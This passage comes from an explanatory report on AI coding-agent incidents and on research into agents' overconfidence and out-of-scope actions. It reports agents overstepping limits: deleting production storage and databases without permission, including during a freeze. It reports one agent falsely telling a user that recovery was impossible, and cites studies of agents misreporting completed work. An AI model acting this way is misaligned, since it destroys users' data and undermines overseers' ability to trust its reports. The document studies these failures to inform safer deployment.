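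Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, and added, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane presented this answer as a written confession. Futurism pointed out that his account depends heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself and is therefore not wholly reliable.

A language model produces such an answer the way it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation. By then the conversation included the outcome, the rules and a question from a user whose data had just disappeared. A detailed apology was a likely continuation, whatever computation had led to the command. The agent can reread the text of its run, as an investigator can, but it has no reliable record of that computation.

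The confession also fits several explanations. An agent could write afterwards that it had guessed whether it had been 99% sure, had been 60% sure, or had never thought about environments. In the first case it was probably overconfident, in the second it took a reckless risk, and in the third it had no confidence to measure.

The agent overstated its fault in one respect. The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent had deleted storage through Railway's API. The rule's wording does not cover that, although its purpose clearly does.

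An earlier case shows that such statements can also be false. In July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted founder Jason Lemkin's production database. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing and that it later admitted to acting "without permission" during a freeze. Lemkin wrote at the time that the agent had also told him he could not restore the database. He tried anyway, and it worked.

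A confession is still useful as a list of things to check. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and an investigator could check the trajectory to see whether it had opened those pages. To get better evidence of what the agent believed, the investigator would restore the run to the point just before the command and repeat it many times. In some copies, the investigator would ask the agent how likely the deletion was to affect only staging. In others, the agent would continue without being asked, because the question itself might make it reconsider. This test requires the saved context and the same model version, so the procedure has to start by preserving both.

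### The dispute over fault

Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, saying that Railway's design exposed every customer with live data on its platform. He criticized Cursor for advertising protection against destructive commands. He left the model's share of responsibility for a later article, but stressed that PocketOS had been using Anthropic's flagship model with explicit safety rules. He concluded that rules in a prompt are only advice and that the services an agent connects to must enforce the limits.

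Other users blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane's reply: "Didn't give it access, it found it." Both sides have a point, because scope and delegated authority differ. PocketOS never meant to let the agent delete live storage, but it had left a working token where the agent could read it.

Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's API lacked an undo and that its process for creating tokens led people to choose more access than they needed. He also attributes the incident partly to the agent, which was acting on its own interpretation of the task. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

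Railway, PocketOS and the makers of the agent could each have prevented the harm, so the table of possible changes does not settle the dispute. It helps to ask who had reason to foresee the danger and who could easily have removed it. The case against Railway is strongest on both counts. One of its customers had lost data through the same command eleven days earlier, and one change to its API could have protected every customer. PocketOS was careless with a password, but had no clear notice of what that password allowed.

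Claude Opus 4.6 made a serious error when it deleted storage on a guess, but a single run does not show how often it would repeat the error or whether another model would do better.

### Kiro, the 48,000 files and the Patriot missile

A similar dispute followed a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* summarises a *Financial Times* report in which anonymous employees said that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had been working autonomously when it ran into a problem and chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

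Amazon attributes the outage to a misconfigured role, meaning that someone had set the access rights incorrectly, and argues that any other tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down By Its AI*, Amazon calls this "user error" and says the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. It also denies the newspaper's claim of a second outage.

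The two explanations are compatible, since Kiro could have chosen to make the deletion and the wrong access rights could have allowed it to go through. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which addresses the permissions but would not improve Kiro's judgement.

Much less is known about a case from September 2026. A developer claimed on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, or about 470 files a second. The developer had removed the post by the time TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported it. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reports that the agent apologised afterwards. If the figures are right, nobody could have reviewed the deletions one by one. The case is of little use for studying calibration because an apology and a file count cannot show what the agent believed.

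Automated systems were making classification errors that people had very little time to catch long before language models existed. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The criteria for that class were broader than the threat from Iraq required. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

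In this case the machine produced the false classification and people took the final action, so leaving the decision to humans did not prevent the harm. The crew had been trained mainly to recognise generic threats, not to spot false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, which limited the crew's contact with units that had a fuller picture of the airspace. Evidence against the classification may have existed elsewhere, but it could not reach the crew in time.

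### Patterns across 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and their colleagues looked for patterns across many such cases. They started with 3,754 records in two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, as of 17 June 2026. They searched by product name, by the tag "agentic" and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They excluded 255 that involved no real agent, caused no actual harm or did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

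The team checked 280 of the records its search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of all the relevant ones. None of the 23 required a new category.

Two researchers developed the categories from the incidents and revised them more than sixteen times. They then independently coded the same 139 incidents, each of which could have several failure types. Their agreement on the failure types ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also coded autonomy as low if a person took part in each of the system's contributions, and as high if the system acted on its own between points of human involvement.

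| Failure type | Incidents | With high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| People cannot tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| Users cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| Users cannot easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 152 | 38 |
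| The failure is visible, but there is no time to intervene | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over control fails | 42 | 17 |
| Those affected cannot undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Behaviour drifts over repeated use | 56 | 13 |
| Old permissions extend to new activities | 44 | 28 |
| People come to depend on the system unhealthily | 54 | 5 |

The team placed PocketOS among the cases with no time to intervene, and Kiro among those where old permissions extended to new activities. Its description of Kiro follows the newspaper's account, including the second outage that Amazon denies. The collections contain publicly reported cases, so the counts reflect what attracted attention and do not show how common each failure is. They also include many chatbot cases, such as emotional dependence on an AI companion, that have little to do with delegated authority.

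The main finding is that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how the agent is deployed, as well as on the model. In one case, a director at Meta watched an agent start to delete her emails. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. She had to end the program on her computer, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

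Wang and colleagues infer the effect of deployment by comparing incidents, without running the same model on the same task under different settings. Railway comes closer to a direct comparison, because customers had 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion made through the dashboard but could not cancel one made through the API. No change in the model would have made a deletion through the API reversible.

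Given this finding, an investigator should also record whether the agent needed approval, whether it ran in the background and how far its permissions reached. Incident reports rarely included these settings, so the team could distinguish only two levels of autonomy. A company investigating its own incident can still recover the settings if it saves them before anyone repairs the system.

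## Measuring whether an agent's confidence matches its results

Researchers need many runs with known outcomes to find out whether an agent's confidence is usually too high. Before collecting data, they have to decide what counts as success, when to ask for the agent's confidence, how to word the question and which tasks to use. Any of these choices can make the same agent look much better or worse.

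### Defining success

Researchers need a check on the agent's success that does not come from the agent. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten programming agents 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of real projects, and ran hidden tests after every request. The agents tended to submit their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. An outside check can also measure the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes cases where tests and health checks passed although the agent had not achieved the outcome it reported.

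The definition also has to say how many attempts must succeed. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single runs but had only a 44% chance of passing the same task in all eight of eight runs. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 44% and 13%. An average confidence of 69% would match Opus 5.5's results for one run but would be 25 points too high for all eight. A company that repeats a job every night needs the stricter definition. Long jobs raise a similar issue. Opus 5.5 completed 84% of Cuadron and Gupta's individual requests, but after 20 requests the project passed every hidden test in only 67% of attempts.

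Badly specified tasks can also distort the count. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. They later excluded 13. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts, and three were not clear true-or-false questions. The model answered the other two correctly as written, but only because the researchers' versions left out a condition of the original problem. An agent with broad permissions can also satisfy a request as worded without doing what the user meant, so the definition of success should cover the user's intent.

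### Asking before, during or after the run

A forecast made before the run can help someone decide whether to delegate a task. One made during the run can help them decide whether to interrupt, and one made afterwards can help them decide whether to accept the result. An agent may forecast well at one of these points and poorly at another, so the researcher should ask the agent for a forecast at the point when someone will use it.

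A researcher can ask for a confidence estimate from either the working agent or a separate copy of the same model that reads the task and the record so far. Asking the working agent may change what it does next. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) studied whether agents can predict how long they will work, and asked for the prediction in a separate session because asking at the start of a run might affect its length. A separate copy leaves the run undisturbed, but it gives a reviewer's confidence, which may differ from the working agent's.

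When asked for a forecast before a short task, a model that reasons privately can solve the task before stating its confidence. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) switched this reasoning off for the short tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* to make sure the forecasts came first.

### Choosing the question and the tasks

Stated confidence is the easiest kind to collect, because any model can write a number, but the question must specify which event the number refers to. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents "How well did you do?" and compared each answer, a score from 0 to 100, with the official score on hidden tests. An agent's own score is not a probability of success, because an agent that expects to pass 80% of the tests may think it has little chance of passing them all. The text around the question can also affect the answer. Barkan and colleagues told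 models that failing a task they had expected to solve would be a very costly mistake, which may have made the forecasts more cautious. Token probabilities, where available, need a separate analysis.

Running each task several times gives a better estimate of an agent's true chance of success than running it once. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had each model attempt each task 32 times by typing commands into a terminal. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times, and Qwen3.5-9B never did. If each model had made only one attempt, there would have been about a one in five chance that both failed and looked equally overconfident.

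The tasks should be about as hard as the intended work. When Suvarna and colleagues moved from an easier benchmark to a harder one, all three models they tested lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell further, so overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 points. The tasks should also require the same kinds of judgement as the intended work. A test of whether an agent can fix bugs would give little evidence of whether the PocketOS agent could tell which environment a storage volume served.

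### Four measures on one example

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It is 90% confident about 60 of them and succeeds on 30 of those. It is 60% confident about the other 40 and succeeds on 10 of those.

The agent's average confidence is 78% (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%), and it succeeds on 40% of the tasks. Its overconfidence is the difference, 38 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with the success rate within each group. The gap is 0.40 in the first group (0.90 − 0.50) and 0.35 in the second (0.60 − 0.25). Weighting the gaps by group size gives 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.38. ECE equals overconfidence here because the agent is overconfident in both groups. If it had been overconfident in one and underconfident in the other, the errors would have partly cancelled in the overconfidence figure but not in ECE. When an agent uses many confidence levels, the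 researcher sorts them into bands, such as 80% to 90%, and the result depends somewhat on the choice of bands.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A success at 90% confidence contributes 0.01 and a failure contributes 0.81. At 60%, a success contributes 0.16 and a failure 0.36. The total over the 100 tasks is 30 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81 + 10 × 0.16 + 30 × 0.36 = 37, or 0.37 per task. A perfect score is 0, and this agent's score is worse than the 0.25 it could get without any information about the tasks by always reporting 50%.

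AUROC compares every success with every failure, which makes 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 900 pairs, the failure does in 300, and the two are tied in 1,200. Counting each tie as half gives (900 + 600) / 2,400 = 0.625, somewhat better than chance.

Now suppose the researcher replaces every 90% with 50% and every 60% with 25%, the success rates of the two groups.

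| Measure | Original confidence | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.38 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.38 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.225 |
| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The relabelled figures are perfectly calibrated, but they separate the agent's successes from its failures no better than before. AUROC is unchanged because it depends only on the order of the figures, which stayed the same. Assigning every task a confidence of 40% would also bring the calibration error to zero, with an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.24. The information in the relabelled figures about which tasks the agent will fail therefore improves the Brier score by only 0.015.

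A company that can check only 40 of the 100 results needs discrimination. Checking the less confident group finds 30 of the 60 failures, while checking 40 results at random would find 24 on average. If the company instead wants to accept results without checking whenever their chance of being right exceeds a threshold, it needs calibration. With the original figures, a 90% threshold would let through 60 results, half of them wrong, whereas no result would qualify after relabelling.

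Relabelling takes little work, but it needs past tasks with known outcomes, and a researcher should test the new labels on tasks not used to set them. It also works only while the agent, the tasks and the question stay much the same.

### Forecasts at every stage of a programming task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues collected forecasts before, during and after the same runs. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The average task required changing 107 lines across about four files.

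A separate copy of the same model made each forecast. Before the run, it could read the task and the project but not run any code. During the run, it received the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change. In a final condition, it had instructions to look for bugs before making its forecast.

| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After looking for bugs |
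|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

All three models were far too confident before and after the run. Across models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks put it below 30%.

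Confidence fell during the run by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so stopping an agent when its forecast fell would have ended many good runs along with the bad ones. For Opus 4.5, the drop was slightly larger on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). Its forecasts 75% of the way through the run were 10 points too low on average, and their AUROC was only 0.52, close to chance. GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC stayed at about 0.53 or below throughout. Gemini 3 Pro may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it succeeded on only 22 tasks, so that estimate is imprecise.

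The forecasts made before the run had slightly better discrimination than those made afterwards, even though the models had less information. AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 0.64 and 0.55 for Opus 4.5. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% intervals are 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after.

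Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one example, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success on a browser task because the right setting would be hard to find without an outside reference. After seeing a tidy change, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the change was wrong.

The bug-finding instruction improved calibration for all three models. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. The instruction also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task, because the reviewer took 23.4 steps on average instead of 12.7.

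The extra spending on bug-finding seems to yield information for only some models. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its forecasts by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, and its AUROC did not improve. Statistically rescaling this model's ordinary reviews, a smoother form of relabelling, gave an ECE of 0.01, far better than bug-finding did. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its forecasts by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Opus 4.5 by 16 and 8. Their AUROCs rose to 0.57 and 0.64, respectively. Bug-finding seems to have uncovered some real bugs for these two models, although neither difference is statistically significant.

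Models' bias towards their own work does not explain the overconfidence. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro were each too confident about both their own changes and the other model's. GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's changes higher than its own, by 19 points.

### Confidence that grew during the work

Barkan and colleagues had reported a different pattern in December 2025. In their first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families predicted whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks and attempted them separately. All of the models were overconfident, although most could separate tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to discriminate better, but there was no such trend in the other two families.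 (The second experiment tested decisions about which tasks to accept.)

The third experiment used 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of problems from real software projects. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Barkan and colleagues tested ten configurations, some of which used the same model with different reasoning settings. Every Claude Sonnet configuration became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident.

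The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, so their AUROC rose at first. Then they slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail, and their AUROC dropped below its starting value. Several recovered much of the loss when asked to reflect on the finished work. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning, confidence separated successes from failures significantly better after the task than at the first step. The configurations that reasoned before answering were no better at forecasting than the others.

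### Why the two studies differ

The most important difference is probably who made the forecast. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent that was doing the work, and its earlier estimates stayed in the conversation, where they could influence later ones. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy of the agent to judge unfinished work it had not done itself, and its instructions mentioned signs of confusion.

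An unfinished change may also look like a failing one. As a reviewer, Opus 4.5 gave an average forecast of success of 17% when it saw three quarters of a run, but 61% when it saw the finished change. If it had found real mistakes in the partial record, its forecast would probably have stayed lower. The agents in the other study had more encouraging information. Their instructions described 70 tool calls as more than the task strictly required, and each status update showed how many they had used.

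The averages also cover different points in the runs. Kaddour and colleagues compared runs at equal fractions of their length. Barkan and colleagues compared them at the same step number and carried an agent's last estimate forward after it finished, so their late averages include many estimates from agents that had already judged their task complete. The benchmarks and most of the models differed too.

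Neither study varied these features one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain. An experiment could resolve much of this uncertainty by pausing the same runs at the same points and giving both sets of instructions to both the working agent and a separate copy. Until someone does this, it is unsafe to assume that a model's confidence as a reviewer matches its confidence while working.

### Results for newer models

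Several studies from autumn 2026 cover more recent models. They estimated different things, so the gaps below are not a ranking.

| Model | What it estimated | Average estimate minus result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Chance of resolving an open conjecture | 51 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Chance of completing a terminal task | 13 to 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Chance of completing a terminal task | 22 to 24 points |
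| Qwen3.5-9B | Chance of completing a terminal task | 38 to 41 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Its score on hidden tests of a program | About 20 points |

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra resolved 9 of the 87 conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues kept, which is impressive for open problems, but its average forecast of success was 62%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always forecasting 50%. Its forecasts were still useful for choosing which problems to try first, with an AUROC of 0.714. It resolved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

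The way Khaitan and colleagues chose the problems probably makes the model look more overconfident than it is. The model listed only conjectures it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and this cutoff favours problems whose chances it overestimated, as in the winner's curse. The nine successes were also not independent, because one argument resolved two linked problems and another resolved three.

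Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its scores on programming tasks, while Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its own. The underestimates may be weak evidence about Opus 5's self-knowledge, because its average score of 96.8% left about 3 points of room to overestimate.

Newer models still struggle to judge finished work. Cuadron and Gupta asked Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 to accept or reject completed code without telling them who had written it. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Kaddour and colleagues found that older models were also poor at telling successes from failures after the work was done. Recognising a hard problem may be easier than finding the mistake in a plausible solution. None of these studies collected probabilities of success from Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

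### What the ordinary measures miss

A single score for a whole set of runs can hide large errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an evaluation protocol in which the agent doing the task forecasts the final outcome at every step. The researcher then reports the signed gap between confidence and success separately for early and late steps, so that overconfidence at one stage cannot cancel underconfidence at the other.

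In the first test, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions by searching for information in at most six steps. ECE over all steps together was 0.125, but the model was 17 points underconfident at the first step and 32 points overconfident at the sixth. Recalibrating all the forecasts together cut the overall ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

The other three models were also most overconfident late in their runs. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's overconfidence rose from 25 points early on to 61 points late, although the late group had only 13 forecasts. In a simulated household with up to 50 steps, Qwen3.5-9B went from 12 points underconfident to 42 points overconfident. Llama-3.1-8B went from 30 points overconfident to 83.

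These results partly reflect which runs last longest. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of the runs that ended after three steps, but in only 13% of those that reached six. An agent that repeated the same forecast at every step would therefore become more overconfident over time. Barkan and colleagues kept finished runs in their averages, so differences in run length cannot explain the increase they found.

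Because long runs so often fail, Lin and colleagues compare every forecast with a baseline that uses only the number of steps elapsed. In the household tasks, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs, while the model's own forecasts scored 0.533. Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts scored 0.293, which means that failed runs tended to receive higher confidence than successful ones. Recalibration brought that model's expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.001, so its forecasts would have ranked best on ECE alone, but it did this by making them nearly constant and therefore useless for telling runs apart.

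**Correlated steps.** As with the earlier 100-step job, an agent can be well calibrated about each step but not about the whole run. Multiplying the steps' chances of success underestimates the run's chance of success when errors occur together, but it can also overestimate it. For example, if two steps each succeed half the time, and the second succeeds only when the first fails, multiplying gives 25% although the run never succeeds.

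It is better to ask an agent directly how confident it is in a whole run than to multiply figures for single steps. In the household tasks, multiplying Qwen3.5-9B's actual single-step success rates over 20 steps implied that 49% of runs would be free of errors, but 62% were. Multiplying stated confidence also compounds small errors in each estimate. When Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers but 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains.

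Correlation between forecasts also reduces the evidence they provide. Qwen2.5-32B made 954 forecasts, but they came from only 300 runs, and all the forecasts in a run share one outcome. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate uncertainty by resampling whole runs. A researcher who has fitted a correction must refit it in each resample, and doing so roughly doubled the width of some intervals.

**Small samples.** Only 15 of the 300 runs reached the sixth step. Researchers often drop groups with fewer than 30 cases, which in this test would have removed the two steps with the worst overconfidence. Keeping small groups can also mislead, because their ECE tends to be too high. Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster on the same pattern of steps, and the ECE of its worst step was typically 2.2 times its overall ECE. They recommend publishing the signed gap and number of cases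 for every step, and using such a simulation to judge whether the worst step is unusual.

**Rare, damaging errors.** The overconfident agent in the earlier deletion example estimates its error rate at 0.1% when the true rate is 2%, so its ECE is only 0.019. That is one twentieth of the ECE in the 100-task example, although its mistakes do far more damage. ECE and the Brier score give every task equal weight, so a researcher should also report the total loss and examine high-stakes actions separately.

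A small test can easily miss such errors. If an agent makes no mistakes in 100 independent runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below the 0.2% threshold from the deletion example would take about 1,500 runs without an error.

The ordinary measures also don't show whether a warning arrives in time. In the household runs where Qwen3.5-9B made an error, the first error came about a third of the way through on average. The model's average confidence in the faulty action was 86%, and only 10% of these runs succeeded. In about 60% of them, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but it had usually used too many steps to finish.

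The decision to intervene depends partly on how much harm an intervention would prevent, so even an accurate and timely probability of failure is not enough to make it. Lin and colleagues base this decision on the expected result of intervening minus the expected result of letting the agent continue. To estimate this difference, researchers have to intervene in some runs, leave comparable ones alone and measure the results of both.

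## Testing whether overconfidence leads to harmful actions

Confidence figures alone cannot show how much harm an agent will do, because an agent may delete a folder when it is only 60% sure it is right, or look inside first even when it is 98% sure. Researchers have to record the agent's actions as well as its estimates, and preferably vary the estimates while keeping everything else the same. Experiments so far cover only parts of this. Some connect confidence to decisions where the worst outcome is a small fictional loss, and others count harmful actions without measuring confidence.

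### Nine contracts in a row

In the second experiment by Barkan and colleagues, each model played a contract programmer and was offered nine short Python tasks, one at a time. A correct program earned $1, and a faulty one cost $1. For each task, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and was told whether the program had passed. Earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

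The tasks came from a pool of 271 that all the models tested at the time had solved and a pool of 193 that all of them had failed. Each model faced all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine offers from the two pools once, so half of all offers were solvable. A model that accepted or declined every offer would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer.

All the models were still too optimistic at the ninth offer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline work and by the fifth offer was accepting only about half the offers. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Profits rose most for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than every Sonnet model.

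These gains came mainly from caution, because the models got only slightly better, or no better, at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model is offered 100 tasks, half of them solvable. If it accepts them all, it earns nothing. If it declines the 50 that look hardest, and 35 of those are unsolvable, it accepts 35 solvable tasks and 15 unsolvable ones and earns $20, without any improvement in how it ranks the tasks. The instructions may have encouraged this caution, since they told models to decline any contract they were not confident about and described past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

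Barkan and colleagues also examined whether the decisions made sense given the stated estimates. They grouped offers by how much money the model had at the time and looked for a cut-off in each group, such as accepting only above 70%. Cut-offs of this kind reproduced nearly all the decisions. At its cut-off p, a model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

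where w is its profit so far and u(w) is the value it places on that profit. With a cut-off of 70%, losing a dollar matters 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as gaining one. A model that cared equally about both would accept anything above 50%. All the models gave more weight to losses.

The models therefore made roughly rational decisions based on overestimates of their chance of success. Their loss aversion partly offset this error. For example, a model that states a 75% chance of success on tasks it solves half the time will still decline them if it requires at least an 80% chance to accept.

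The evidence for rationality has limits. Barkan and colleagues fitted the cut-offs to the same decisions they then used them to explain. They also checked that u rises with profit, but any cut-off strictly between 0 and 100% guarantees this. Each model also wrote its estimate and decision on a single line, which may have made the two agree more than they otherwise would.

### Decisions when the stakes change

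A fixed confidence cut-off would explain both this result and the seemingly contradictory one from Wang and colleagues, who found that models in their abstention test kept answering hard questions whatever the penalty for a mistake. The contracts always carried a $1 penalty, so a model that accepts everything above 70% looks rational there. In the abstention test, the correct cut-off rises from 50% when the penalty is one point to 99% when it is 100 points, so a model that stays at 70% loses many points.

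The abstention test can also roughly separate losses caused by false confidence from losses caused by ignoring doubt. Wang and colleagues calculated how each model would have scored if a program had applied the correct cut-off to its stated confidence. They scaled the scores by the size of the penalty, so that a model that always abstains gets 0. At penalties of ten points or more, GPT-5-nano's score on very hard questions would have risen from −0.69 to almost 0, so nearly all of its loss came from answering despite its stated doubts. Gemini 3 Flash's score would have risen from −0.52 to −0.17. About a third of its loss would have remained because it was highly confident in many wrong answers.

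Better calibration would therefore have helped Gemini 3 Flash, but it would have done little for GPT-5-nano unless that model also acted on its confidence estimates. Also telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding made almost no difference to any of them.

### Harmless requests with room to overstep

Declining a question or a contract is a much simpler decision than choosing what to delete. In OverEager-Gen, a benchmark published in May 2026, Qu and colleagues studied actions with real effects on files. All of its requests are harmless, and an agent can complete each task without exceeding its scope.

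The team began with 101 scenarios in 24 categories, such as clean-ups that go too far and needless collection of passwords. Each scenario contains traps, which are out-of-scope actions the agent could take, such as deleting the only copy of a file. A program then created variants by changing the style of the request, the layout of the files, the amount of distracting material, the choice of traps, and how clearly the request states its limits.

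The team used scripted sequences of actions with different degrees of caution to check that a variant could be used to distinguish careful agents from careless ones. They kept the variant only if the reckless script triggered every trap that the cautious one did and at least one more, which left 500 scenarios.

The team kept two logs of each run. One came from intercepting commands to the operating system, and the other came from the agent program itself, because agents can read and edit files with built-in tools that bypass the first log. The team also compared all the files before and after the run, then used fixed rules rather than a model to decide whether the agent had triggered a trap.

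About 7,500 runs covered 15 combinations of agent product and model.

| Agent product | Overeager runs, range across models | With Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 0.2% to 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 5.4% to 13.8% | 5.4% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.0% to 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 11.8% to 27.7% | 27.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, so the software around a model can matter more than the choice of model. Qu and colleagues attribute the low rates in OpenHands to its tendency to stop and ask whether to continue. They did not vary that feature on its own, so other differences between the products could contribute. They also switched off permission prompts, so these rates do not apply to the products with their usual safeguards.

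A model that overstepped in fewer runs could still do worse damage. In Claude Code, GLM-4.6 overstepped in fewer than half as many runs as Sonnet 4.6 but triggered 39 traps that the team had classed as critical, compared with 14 for Sonnet 4.6.

Two people checked 50 of the runs, including 25 that the rules had flagged. They rejected six of those flags and found no mistakes among the runs that the rules had cleared. All six rejected flags were in one category, where an empty final record of files could trigger a rule. That category made up about 18% of the flagged Claude Code runs in a repeat of the benchmark, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

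The earlier figures for Claude Code, 0.0% with a statement of the authorised scope and 17.1% without it, come from running it with GLM-4.6 on 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in that statement. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% with the statement to 15.8% without it.

The effect was much smaller in the full benchmark, where all five features varied at once. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs without a statement of limits and in 11.8% of runs with an explicit one, a difference that could easily be chance. Results on the 76 scenarios were also unstable. Without the statement, another model, MiniMax-M2.7, overstepped in 21.1% of runs in one round and 6.6% in another. Stating the scope clearly takes little effort and sometimes helps a great deal, but it probably won't eliminate overstepping.

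*SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark, found overeager behaviour in 19.5% of 10,000 harmless runs. It steers each agent's runs towards the kinds of scenario that have already triggered such behaviour, so this figure is the success rate of a targeted search and does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work.

### Continuing real sessions

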